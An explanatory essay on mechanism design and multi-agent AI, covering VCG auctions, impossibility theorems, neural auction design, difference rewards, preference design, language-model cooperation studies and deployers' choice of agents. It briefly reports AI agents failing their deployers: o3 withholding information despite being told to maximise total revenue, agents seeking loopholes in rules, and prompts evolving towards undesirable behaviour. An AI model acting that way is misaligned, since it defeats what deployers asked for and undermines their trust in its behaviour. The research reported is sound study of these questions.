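$$p_i \;=\; \max_{b}\sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*)$$

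The first term is what the others could have had without $i$, and the second is what they get with $i$ present, so each agent pays for the harm its participation does to the others. When one item is for sale, this rule is Vickrey's auction, in which the winner keeps the second-highest bidder from getting the item and pays that bidder's value. If nobody assigns a negative value to any outcome, no agent receives money or pays more than its reported value for the chosen outcome.

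Now the cloud provider has two identical blocks to sell. A values the pair at 10 but a single block at nothing. B values one block at 7, and C values one at 6. Serving B and C creates a value of 13, compared with 10 for serving A, so B and C win.

| Winner | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 10 (A takes both) | 6 | 4 |
| **C** | 10 (A takes both) | 7 | 3 |

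Each winner gains 3. B would pay 4 after any report above 4. After any report below 4, A would get both blocks, which B would want only if a block were worth less than 4 to it. If the winners paid their own bids instead, B and C would need to outbid A together, and each would be tempted to bid low and leave the other to make up the difference.

### What remains for the agent designer

Under a dominant-strategy mechanism, an agent does best to report its true type, whatever the other agents do. The agent designer therefore doesn't need opponent models, restricted responses or equilibrium calculations, at least for a single encounter. If the same agents meet repeatedly, an agent's report may still influence what its rivals do later.

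The designer still has to work out what the deployer wants, which can be hard. Programs in the Trading Agent Competition had to assemble each trip from goods sold in separate auctions. In a VCG auction of all the goods at once, they could have submitted a value for each possible trip and let the auctioneer combine the goods.

Experiments with language models support the advice to stop modelling opponents. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, bid against two rivals in second-price auctions for items worth up to 49 dollars. They chose older models because these still made mistakes. All four models bid too low, by averages of 0.5 to 5.3 dollars. Their most common plan was to bid just under their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only in a first-price auction. Prompting them to consider what their opponents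 would do raised the average error from 3.16 to 3.93 dollars. Telling them instead that their bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, lowered it from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars. With only four models, neither change is statistically reliable across models.

Changing the form of the auction had a clearer effect. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises step by step and each bidder only decides whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left pays the price at which the previous one dropped out, so the winner and the price are the same as in a sealed second-price auction. In this format, the models' average bids were between 0.1 and 1.2 dollars too low. The two formats are interchangeable under the revelation principle, but the clock auction is also obviously strategy-proof. At any point where a bidder might deviate from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest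 is at least as good as the best result of deviating. A bidder can see this without working through what the others might have bid.

Stronger models need less help from the rules. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's bids in second-price auctions differed from the theoretical bid by 8.69% on average, while those of GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, differed by 0.20%. In first-price auctions, where GPT-5-mini had to calculate an equilibrium, its bids differed by only 0.08%. This weakens the argument for choosing rules that make bidding easy. However, the first-price calculation depends on how values are distributed and how rivals bid, which a second-price bidder doesn't need to know. The experiment provided this information because its rules fixed the distribution and GPT-5-mini's rivals were copies of itself.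 Bidders in a market often don't have it.

The agent does need to know its own value. The proofs for the second-price auction and VCG assume private values, meaning that nothing the other bidders know would change what the item is worth to the agent. If an item is worth the same to everyone but each agent has only an estimate, the agent with the highest estimate has probably guessed too high, and bidding the estimate honestly is a mistake known as the winner's curse. In second-price auctions of this kind, even GPT-5-mini's bids were off by 14.80%.

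### Goals that no rules can reach

VCG also assumes that agents can pay, and that a payment of 1 always offsets a value of 1. Often agents can't pay, such as when several of them vote on a joint plan. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that honesty is hard to guarantee without payments. Suppose there are three or more outcomes, but finitely many, voters may rank them in any strict order, and each outcome wins under some set of votes. Then a voting rule makes honesty a dominant strategy only if it is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Under any other rule, some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting, as when supporters of a hopeless candidate vote for their second choice.

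The theorem's conditions also suggest ways around it. Majority voting is truthful when there are only two outcomes. With more, the designer needs to know that some rankings won't occur. Suppose three agents set the temperature of a shared office. Their ideals are 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each prefers temperatures closer to its ideal. If the building uses the average of their reports, honest reports give 21, and the third agent can get 25 by claiming to want 37. If the building uses the median, the result is 20. The third agent can't raise it by exaggerating, and reporting less than 20 would lower it.

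Money brings an impossibility of its own. Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a seller with one item and one potential buyer, each with a private value for it. The two values are independent, and they come from ranges that overlap and in which every value is possible. In 1983 they proved that no mechanism for this situation can have all of the following properties:

- Truthful reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium.
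- Both sides expect to do at least as well as by staying away.
- No outside party puts money in or takes it out.
- Trade takes place whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

VCG fails on the third. If the item is worth 3 to the seller and 8 to the buyer, the buyer pays 3 and the seller receives 8, so someone else must supply the other 5. A fixed price needs no subsidy and gives neither side a reason to lie, but it prevents some worthwhile trades. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a price of 1/2 allows half of the worthwhile trades and captures three quarters of the possible gain, because the trades it prevents are mostly the less valuable ones. The theorem applies to AI agents however capable they are, because it depends on each side's private information, not on errors in reasoning.

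### What truthfulness costs

A seller may also dislike VCG because it can bring in little money. In the two-block example the provider receives 7, although A offered 10. The provider receives less than A's offer whenever B and C win. If their values are $b$ and $c$, neither above 10, they pay $10 - c$ and $10 - b$, a total of $20 - b - c$. They win only if $b + c$ exceeds 10, which makes the total less than 10. Their total payment falls as their values rise, and if both values are 10 the provider gets nothing, because either bid alone already matches A's. The same weakness can reward a bidder for posing as two. The weakness comes from A's all-or-nothing demand. If instead every bidder wants a single block and there are $k$ blocks, each winner pays the highest losing bid.

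Even without this problem, maximising total value is different from maximising profit. With two bidders whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, first-price and second-price auctions both earn the seller 1/3 on average. According to Nisan, a second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2 is still truthful and earns 5/12, but it leaves the item unsold when both values are below 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. Myerson showed in 1981 how to find the most profitable auction for one item when bidders have independent private values, and in this case it is the second-price auction with that minimum price.

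VCG can also be impossible to run. In an auction of 30 different items, a bidder would have to value more than a billion combinations, and the auctioneer would have to find the best of all possible allocations. Engineers normally handle such problems with a fast algorithm that finds a good solution instead of the best one. With VCG, that destroys the incentive to be honest, because the proof requires the mechanism to maximise the total value. Otherwise, an agent may gain by lying in a way that steers the algorithm to a better result. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* cites a case in which it is known how much value is lost by requiring truthfulness as well as speed. When additional items are worth less to a bidder the more it already has, fast algorithms can guarantee a constant share of the best total value. Fast truthful mechanisms that learn bidders' values by asking about one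 combination at a time can guarantee only a share that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of items.

Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen founded algorithmic mechanism design, the study of such conflicts, in 1999. In their main example, a designer divides a set of jobs among $n$ machines with different owners, and only a machine's owner knows how long each job would take on it. The designer wants the last job to finish as early as possible. VCG assigns each job to the machine whose owner reports the shortest time and pays that owner an amount equal to the second-shortest reported time. Suppose there are ten jobs and ten machines, and every job takes 60 minutes on every machine except the first, where it takes 59. VCG sends all ten jobs to the first machine, which needs 590 minutes to finish them. Giving each machine one job would finish them all in 60 minutes.

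In general, VCG can take up to $n$ times as long as the best schedule. *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (2020) recounts that Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2, and conjectured that none can guarantee a ratio below $n$. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. More computing power would not help, because the limit comes from requiring truthfulness. Randomising helps somewhat. One truthful mechanism that chooses its rules at random has a ratio of about $n/2$, and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) gives a lower bound of $(n+1)/2$.

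### One good equilibrium or only good ones

A truthful mechanism has at least one good equilibrium, but it may also have bad ones. In the second-price auction where A, B and C value the item at 10, 7 and 4, suppose B bids 20 while A and C bid 0. B wins and pays nothing. A could win only by paying 20, so it has no reason to change its bid, and neither does C. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the item goes to B even though A values it more. The equilibrium is fragile, because if A bid 15, B would pay 15 for an item it values at 7. Agents that adjust to one another over many auctions might still settle on it.

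Theorists distinguish partial implementation, in which at least one equilibrium gives the desired outcome, from full implementation, in which the equilibria give the desired outcomes and no others. In the database example, a fine of exactly 1 only partially implements cooperation, and any higher fine fully implements it. Designers can often break ties in this way with a small extra payment or penalty.

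In 1977, Eric Maskin worked out when full implementation is possible if agents know one another's preferences but the designer doesn't. The goal must be monotonic: if it selects an outcome, and preferences then change without that outcome falling behind any other in anyone's ranking, it must still select that outcome. With three or more agents, monotonicity is also sufficient if the goal has "no veto power", meaning that it always selects any outcome that all agents, or all but one, like best.

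A designer of rules for strangers' agents has good reason to want full implementation. With partial implementation, someone has to steer the agents to the right equilibrium, and the rules were supposed to make that coordination unnecessary.

### Letting computers find the rules

Myerson's formula only covers sales of a single item. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that with several items, the most profitable rules can involve enormous menus, elaborate lotteries and sudden jumps in who gets what, so theorists rarely find them by hand. In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer works out a mechanism for each situation.

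Since the late 2010s most of this work has used neural networks. In RegretNet, the best-known design, a network with parameters $w$ receives the bids and outputs an allocation and payments $p_i^w$. Its training looks for

$$\max_w\; \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\sum_i p_i^w(v)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_{v'_i} u_i^w\big(v_i;(v'_i,v_{-i})\big) - u_i^w(v_i;v)\Big] = 0 \;\text{ for every } i$$

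Here $u_i^w(v_i; v)$ is the payoff of a bidder with true values $v_i$ when the reports are $v$. The constraint applies to the bidder's regret, which is the most it could have gained by lying. In practice, training penalises regret instead of ruling it out, so the auction is only approximately truthful.

Regret is hard to measure because doing so requires finding a bidder's most profitable lie. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a numerical search can only underestimate regret. A measured regret near zero may mean that the auction is nearly truthful, or that the search missed a profitable lie that a bidder's agent will find.

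Some networks are built so that agents can't gain by lying. For each agent, they learn a menu of outcomes and prices that the agent's own report can't change, and they always give the agent the option that is best for its reported type. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible exactly when it in effect works this way. In the second-price auction, for example, A's menu is the item for 7 or nothing for 0. According to Kong and colleagues, however, built-in guarantees of this kind often reduce revenue, and methods that formally verify a finished network don't scale well.

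They propose auditing networks after training. They took a trained auction network called CITransNet and described its internal states as combinations of 512 features, with at most 32 active at a time. Then they turned individual features up and down to see which ones changed revenue, welfare or the bidders' gains from lying. A regulator might one day use such an audit, but it wouldn't prove that bidders can't gain from lying.

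Rules written as programs are easier to inspect. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) uses a language model to propose and revise hospital policies as short programs that people can read. A simulator tests each policy on providers who respond in their own interest, and scores it subject to limits on safety and access to care. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) uses AI-guided search to analyze an existing rule, under which a random draw determines whether the buyer or the seller names the price.

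Language models can also revise rules while agents interact. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), one model reads what all the players have seen. It may then add rules to their instructions, or change who talks to whom and for how many rounds. The model can't yet change payoffs, and the paper calls the approach "fairly bare-bone".

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) identifies a larger gap in automated mechanism design, which mostly assumes that agents have explicit payoffs and a finite list of actions in a fairly stable environment. General-purpose agents take on open-ended tasks, change their strategies and look for loopholes in the wording of the rules. The paper proposes a search in which language models criticise draft rules, devise attacks on them and revise the text in response. Varian's warning applies to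 any such search, because the resulting rules are only as good as the simulated participants used to find them.

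## The case for designing what agents want

Mechanism designers need fines and auctions because they have to take participants' preferences as given. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) points out that AI developers, by contrast, have to specify what their agents pursue. A developer who can choose what an agent wants may be able to remove a conflict of interest instead of charging agents for acting on it.

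### A weight on the other's payoff

Take the prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B again, without the fine. Suppose A's builder makes its agent maximise $u_A + w\,u_B$, so that a unit of payoff for B counts as much as $w$ units for A. The agent then values the four outcomes as follows:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 + 2*w* | 3*w* |
| **A defects** | 3 | 1 + *w* |

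If B cooperates, cooperating is better when $2 + 2w > 3$. If B defects, cooperating is better when $3w > 1 + w$. Both conditions reduce to $w > 1/2$, so cooperation is strictly dominant when $w$ exceeds that threshold. The threshold is the same because cooperating always lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 2. If both agents have a weight above $1/2$, each company gets 2, and nobody has to detect defections or collect fines.

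Suppose only A's agent has the weight, say 0.6, and B's agent is selfish. B's agent defects, but A's agent still cooperates because it values this outcome at 1.8 and mutual defection at 1.6. Company B gets 3 and company A gets 0, though A would have got 1 with a selfish agent.

The argument for designing preferences is therefore strongest for a party that builds all the agents, like the firm with the warehouse robots, because rivals that build their own agents can each leave the weight out.

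### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the case in which one designer builds all the agents. They had in mind systems such as satellite constellations and communication networks, where no central computer can direct every part and each part has to learn from a reward. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) contrasts the designer of such a system with an anti-trust regulator, who has to add incentives to goals that people already have. The designer controls the agents' "entire 'psychology'" and so does not need auctions to make them honest.

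One could reward every agent with social welfare $W$, but the agents would find it hard to learn from. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reward of 3 may mean that the agent cooperated with a defector or that it defected against a cooperator. With hundreds of agents, the effect of any one agent's choice is lost among the effects of the others. Wolpert and Tumer's solution was to subtract the welfare that would have resulted if the agent had taken a fixed default action $d_i$:

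$$D_i(a) = W(a_i, a_{-i}) - W(d_i, a_{-i})$$

They called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like without him. Engineers now usually call it the difference reward.

If defection is the default in the prisoner's dilemma, A's agent gets a reward of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever B does. This is because cooperating instead of defecting raises welfare from 3 to 4 if B cooperates, and from 2 to 3 if B defects. The agent can now learn from its own reward that cooperation is better, without knowing what B did.

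The method works in any game because the agent's action doesn't affect the second term. If the agent changes its action, $D_i$ and $W$ change by the same amount, so the agent can raise its reward only by raising welfare. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) extends the proof to systems that develop over time. In this extension, the subtracted term leaves out everything the agent's action influenced, and nobody has to predict how the other agents would have behaved without it.

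Their traffic example shows how selfish choices can leave every driver worse off. Six drivers travel between two towns by two roads. Each road has one stretch with a cost of $10x$ per driver when $x$ drivers use it and another with a cost of $50 + x$. Three drivers take each road, and each has a total cost of 83. Then a new link, with a cost of $10 + x$, lets drivers go straight from one $10x$ stretch to the other. The first driver to use it cuts their own cost from 83 to 81 but adds 28 to the combined cost of the other five. Other drivers have the same incentive, and in equilibrium each of the six has a cost of 92. With the difference reward, the first driver's reward would fall by 26, the net increase in total cost, so that driver would stay on the old road.

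In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations of data networks, routers that sent packets along the lowest-cost path had costs as much as 32% higher than routers that learned from a version of the difference reward, even though the learning routers had only rough estimates of costs. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compares three rewards for agents that have to spread themselves well over several options. Agents rewarded with the total welfare eventually found the best arrangement, but agents with the difference reward found it far sooner. When the agents at each option split its value equally, results were poor and got worse over time.

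The difference reward closely resembles a VCG payment, which also leaves an agent with the total value of the outcome minus an amount it can't influence. Both methods make an agent's payoff reflect its effect on the others. VCG does this with money and doesn't change the agent's preferences, so it works on agents that other people built. The difference reward is computed in training and requires no money, but the designer must control the training and know $W$. If part of $W$ is what an outcome is worth to a rival company, the designer has to ask that company, which may not answer honestly.

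### Dividing the credit

Agents that all want the best joint result may still fail to reach it. Marden and Wierman note in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage* that with the difference reward, every welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium, but worse outcomes can be equilibria too. If the two firms in the disc-format game both cared only about their joint profit, they could still be stuck with CDs, because a firm that switched alone would lower that profit.

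Marden and Wierman work on utility design, which means assigning payoffs to the parts of an engineered system so that they settle on a good arrangement by themselves. One of their examples has two players and two resources, which could be sensors and sites. At the north site, sensor 1 is worth 6 alone, sensor 2 is worth 4 alone, and the pair is worth 6. At the south site, the values are 5, 1 and 10. The best arrangement puts both sensors in the south.

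If the sensors at a site share its value equally, each gets 5 when both are in the south. Sensor 1 then moves north, where it gets 6. This leaves sensor 2 with 1, so it moves north too, and each gets 3. Sensor 1 then returns south, where it gets 5. Sensor 2 now gets 4 in the north, so it also returns south, where it gets 5. Both sensors are back where they started, so the cycle repeats and they never settle.

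Two other rules do produce an equilibrium:

| Rule | Rewards with both in the south | Where the sensors settle | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 5 and 5 | nowhere | varies |
| **Difference reward** (default: switched off) | 9 and 5 | both south | 10 |
| **Shapley value** | 7 and 3 | sensor 1 south, sensor 2 north | 9 |

The difference reward leads the sensors to the best arrangement, but the rewards total 14 when the welfare is only 10. This is a problem if the rewards are money, but not if they are just numbers in a program. The Shapley value gives each sensor its average contribution over all the orders in which the sensors could arrive, and these shares always add up to the actual welfare. But it gives sensor 2 only 3 in the south, when sensor 2 could get 4 by working alone in the north.

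Marden and Wierman (2013) proved in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* that this difficulty is general. If payoffs must be local, scalable and add up exactly to the welfare, no design can ensure that the best allocation is an equilibrium. Even ensuring that some equilibrium exists requires Shapley values, which are slow to compute when there are many agents. Designers can avoid both limits by letting payoffs depend on an additional state variable.

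*Compensation Design* (2026) studies rewards that are real payments, where the designer has a budget and participants have private costs of taking part. Setting these rewards is again a mechanism design problem, and the paper finds that Shapley shares may leave no equilibrium in which each participant makes a definite choice.

### Identities and beliefs

A builder also decides where one agent ends and another begins. Conitzer imagines two self-driving cars of the same make meeting on the road. Each can drive aggressively or defensively, and the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. If the cars were separate selfish agents, both would drive aggressively. But they run the same program, so either both will drive aggressively or both will drive defensively.

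Decision theorists disagree about whether a car should reason like this in the moment. Under the standard view, causal decision theory, the argument fails because one car's choice doesn't cause the other's. The manufacturer doesn't need to settle the dispute, since it can commit both cars to defensive driving when it writes the program. The cars then cooperate without either caring about the other, but this works only between copies. An aggressive car from a rival make would still take advantage of them.

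Customers limit what the manufacturer can choose. Conitzer cites an argument by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that people would be unlikely to buy a self-driving car that didn't put its occupants first. Selfish cars might then save more lives than considerate ones, because more people would switch to the safer technology.

Designing an agent's beliefs becomes difficult when the agent forgets things, as it may have to in order to protect its users' privacy. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss decides whether a sleeper wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), and she can't remember an earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. Conitzer suggests that the builder of an agent may not need the answer, as long as they combine whichever belief they pick with a suitable decision rule.

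### Prompts and fine-tuning

Developers and deployers can influence a language model's $w$ only by instructing or training it, and both methods are imprecise.

Instructions work better on some models than on others. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) put groups of agents in charge of a shared fish stock and prompted them to be altruistic or selfish. Among larger models, the altruistic groups did better. Smaller models told to be altruistic sometimes caught so little that they starved. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models fell into two types, egoistic and altruistic, and that varying the prompt did not change a model's type.

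An instruction may fail even when an agent loses nothing by following it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran groups of ten copies of the same model for 20 rounds. To complete a task and earn revenue, an agent needed pieces of information that other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the prompt told all ten agents to maximise the system's total revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as perfect play would have, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%.

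To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when a program granted every request, so it could do the work. It reached 15% when a program made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that withheld information. A firm that owns every agent may therefore still need incentives to get the behaviour it asked for.

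Training can shape an agent's preferences more deeply. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) starts from two utility functions, one purely selfish and one moral, and calculates the choices each implies in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn. It then uses those choices as examples to fine-tune GPT-4o. This is about as close as one can come to installing a chosen preference, but a deployer also needs to know whether the preference carries over to other situations. In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's agreement with duty-based ethics on unfamiliar dilemmas from about 0.21 to 0.66. Training for utilitarian choices also carried over, but virtue ethics was harder to instil.

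### Reasoning and cooperation

In 2025 two groups of researchers reported that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave eight models, or settings of models, 100 trials each of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma:

| Developer | Cooperation without extended reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
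| **Google** (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek** (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| **Anthropic** (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same with thinking) | 100 | 96 |

In a one-shot public goods game, where contributions are doubled and split equally among the group, GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through fifteen steps of reasoning.

These models may have been reasoning well. Defection is the dominant strategy in a one-shot dilemma, so a deployer who wants a self-interested agent should prefer o1 to GPT-4o. Reasoning also seems to be only part of the explanation. In the last two rows of the table, DeepSeek's model rarely cooperated even without reasoning, and Anthropic's kept cooperating when it reasoned.

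In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a repeated public goods game. Each copy received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and could join a group whose members were able to reward and punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, with 9.3 tokens on the low reasoning setting and 12.6 on the high one. Its earnings still fell, because its agents relied more on punishment, which leaves both sides with less.

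Work from 2026 suggests that training is the larger influence. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative with each generation, starting at 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A deployer that upgrades its model may therefore change its agent's preferences unintentionally.

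Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, so even a selfish agent could have had reason to cooperate early on. The final round is better evidence of motive because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it had cooperated in more than half of its earlier decisions. One would expect this pattern from an agent that valued cooperation only for its later benefits.

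Reasoning seems to make models respond more closely to incentives, and this can favour cooperation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 took more account of their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. They cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was also best for the player itself, while the non-reasoning models did not always cooperate. Removing the reasoning doesn't reliably make an agent cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that without explicit reasoning, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 99% of the time in one dilemma when it could see the last three rounds, and never when it could see the last five.

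### Exploited or replaced

The main objection to designing what agents want is the result of 0 against 3 when rivals build their own agents. Tewolde and colleagues add that prosocial prompts and fine-tuning depend on well-meaning users or developers, while optimisation in one-shot dilemmas tends towards defection. This can happen without anyone intending it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a language model edits traders' prompts, and market success determines which prompts survive. The prompts evolved towards undesirable behaviour even though the experimenters had set no objective and the agents didn't know they were being selected.

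Kind agents can do as well as selfish ones if they mostly meet each other. Suppose a kind agent, which always cooperates, meets another kind agent with probability $q$, and a selfish agent meets a kind one with probability $r$. The kind agent averages $2q$ and the selfish agent $3r + (1 - r) = 1 + 2r$, so the kind agent does better when $q - r > 1/2$. If agents meet at random, $q$ equals $r$ and the selfish agent averages 1 more.

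In Li and Shirado's repeated public goods game, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in mixed groups of four by free-riding on it. But all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, against 740 for all-o1 groups. A deployer with some say over whom its agent deals with could therefore benefit from giving it cooperative preferences and matching it with other cooperative agents.

Selfish agents may also hinder one another. In the simulated society of *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents prompted to be selfish treated others of their own type as their most dangerous competitors and attacked them, while moral agents joined forces and outnumbered them in every fight. This is weak evidence about markets, because the prompt stressed survival and reproduction, and a shrewder selfish agent would form alliances too.

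A builder can also make kindness conditional, so that the agent gives weight to another agent's interests only if that agent does the same. This needs no special knowledge when the agents interact repeatedly, and GPT-4o cooperated less as it gained experience with o1. In a single encounter, the agent has to recognise the other's preferences beforehand, and a selfish agent gains by pretending to be kind.

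The distinction between systems with one builder and systems with many is also less sharp for language models than for the programs Wolpert and Tumer studied, because a few developers train the models that many rival deployers use. Affonso found that Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, so one developer's training can give similar dispositions to agents on both sides of a deal. But deployers choose the models and write the prompts, and one that loses money because its agent is too generous can tell the agent to be tougher or replace it.

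## The case that choosing an agent is itself a game

When a deployer replaces its agent, its rivals face a different opponent and may replace theirs too. If they do, agent design and mechanism design are hard to separate. An agent designer is wrong to treat the other agents as fixed if their deployers will respond. Deployers will also pick new agents to suit new rules, so a mechanism designer needs to consider more than today's agents.

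Choices that make sense for each deployer can have bad results when many deployers make them. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of job applications, which have become much easier to submit. This helps any one applicant, but many firms now report receiving several times as many applications as in earlier years.

Economists studied the choice of an agent long before AI agents existed. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) examined whether people delegate because it gives them a strategic advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A deployer that sends an agent that never swerves does well if the rival knows this, because the rival's best response is to swerve. If the rival can't tell, the agent's stubbornness doesn't influence it, and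 the two may crash.

A deployer can make such a choice just by picking a language model. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play five games against one another. In the game of chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 did not swerve in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions always swerved.

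### The agent design game

*Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes the choice of agents as a formal game. The players are the deployers, and player $i$'s options $A_i$ are the agents it could deploy, which may differ in model, prompt, tools or training. The payoff $u_i(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is player $i$'s expected earnings after all the chosen agents have interacted, minus the cost of its own agent. In equilibrium, no deployer would gain by swapping its agent for another.

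In their main example, the agents of two companies negotiate a contract. Company 1 chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. Company 2 has the same choice, and also decides whether to give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Better models and the tool make the deal more valuable, but the tool also gives company 2 a larger share of it. The payoffs, company 1's first, are:

| | 1: expensive | 1: cheap |
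|---|---|---|
| **2: expensive** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **2: expensive, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **2: cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The cheap model is strictly dominant for company 1, and the cheap model with the tool is strictly dominant for company 2. The only equilibrium therefore gives each company a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, with payoffs of 3.91 for company 1 and 4.23 for company 2.

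When both companies use cheap models, the tool is wasteful because it adds 0.24 to the value of the deal but costs 0.91. Company 2 uses it anyway because it raises company 2's share of the deal from 45% to 53%. Company 2 gains 0.96, or 0.05 after paying for the tool, and company 1 loses 0.72. The numbers are invented, so the example proves that such failures are possible but isn't evidence of how common they are.

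### Bans and payments

If a platform bans the tool, both companies still choose cheap models, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. Expensive models would lower the total, adding 4.22 to the value of the deal but 4.55 to the costs. But company 2 is 0.05 worse off under the ban, so it has a reason to oppose or evade it unless company 1 shares its gain. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that bans can encourage circumvention and that forbidding legitimate tools may hold back innovation.

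An outside party can also pay deployers to choose differently. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2003), in *K-Implementation*, asked what someone can achieve who cannot change the rules, forbid anything or collect fines, and whose only power is that the players trust its promises to pay. They assumed only that players avoid dominated strategies. In a finite game, the lowest cost of securing an outcome $z$ is then

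$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z_i, z_{-i})\big]$$

This is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to depart from $z$.

In the bargaining example, getting company 2 to drop the tool costs 0.05, because company 1 already prefers the cheap model. The payer promises to give company 2 0.05 for leaving the tool off if company 1 uses the cheap model, and slightly more than 0.23 if company 1 uses the expensive one. Leaving the tool off is then dominant for company 2, and the payer never owes the larger amount because company 1 won't use the expensive model. Getting both companies to use expensive models without the tool would cost 1.74 but raise their total payoff by only 0.34.

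The formula gives a cost of zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium. A promise can therefore select one equilibrium from several without the payer spending anything. Madmon and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two companies that must choose a message format for their agents. Company 1 has a powerful language model and prefers free-form language, while company 2 pays more to process language and prefers structured messages:

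| | 2: language | 2: structured |
|---|---|---|
| **1: language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **1: structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

The companies are in equilibrium when both choose the same format, whichever it is, and their total payoff is then 8. In another equilibrium, both companies choose at random and often fail to match, with an expected total payoff of only 11/6.

Suppose an outside party promises to pay company 1 6 if it uses language while company 2 uses structured messages. Company 1 would then get 4 from that mismatch, more than the 3 it would get by switching to structured messages, so language is now strictly dominant for it. Company 2 can work this out and chooses language too, so the outside party never has to pay. Company 1 gets 5 and company 2 gets 3. A similar promise to company 2 would have made structured messages the standard and reversed these payoffs.

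### Recommendations and information

A joint recommendation can divide the gains more evenly. The outside party tosses a coin and recommends language to both companies or structured messages to both. Each company knows that the other has received the same recommendation, so neither gains by ignoring it. Each gets 4 on average. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

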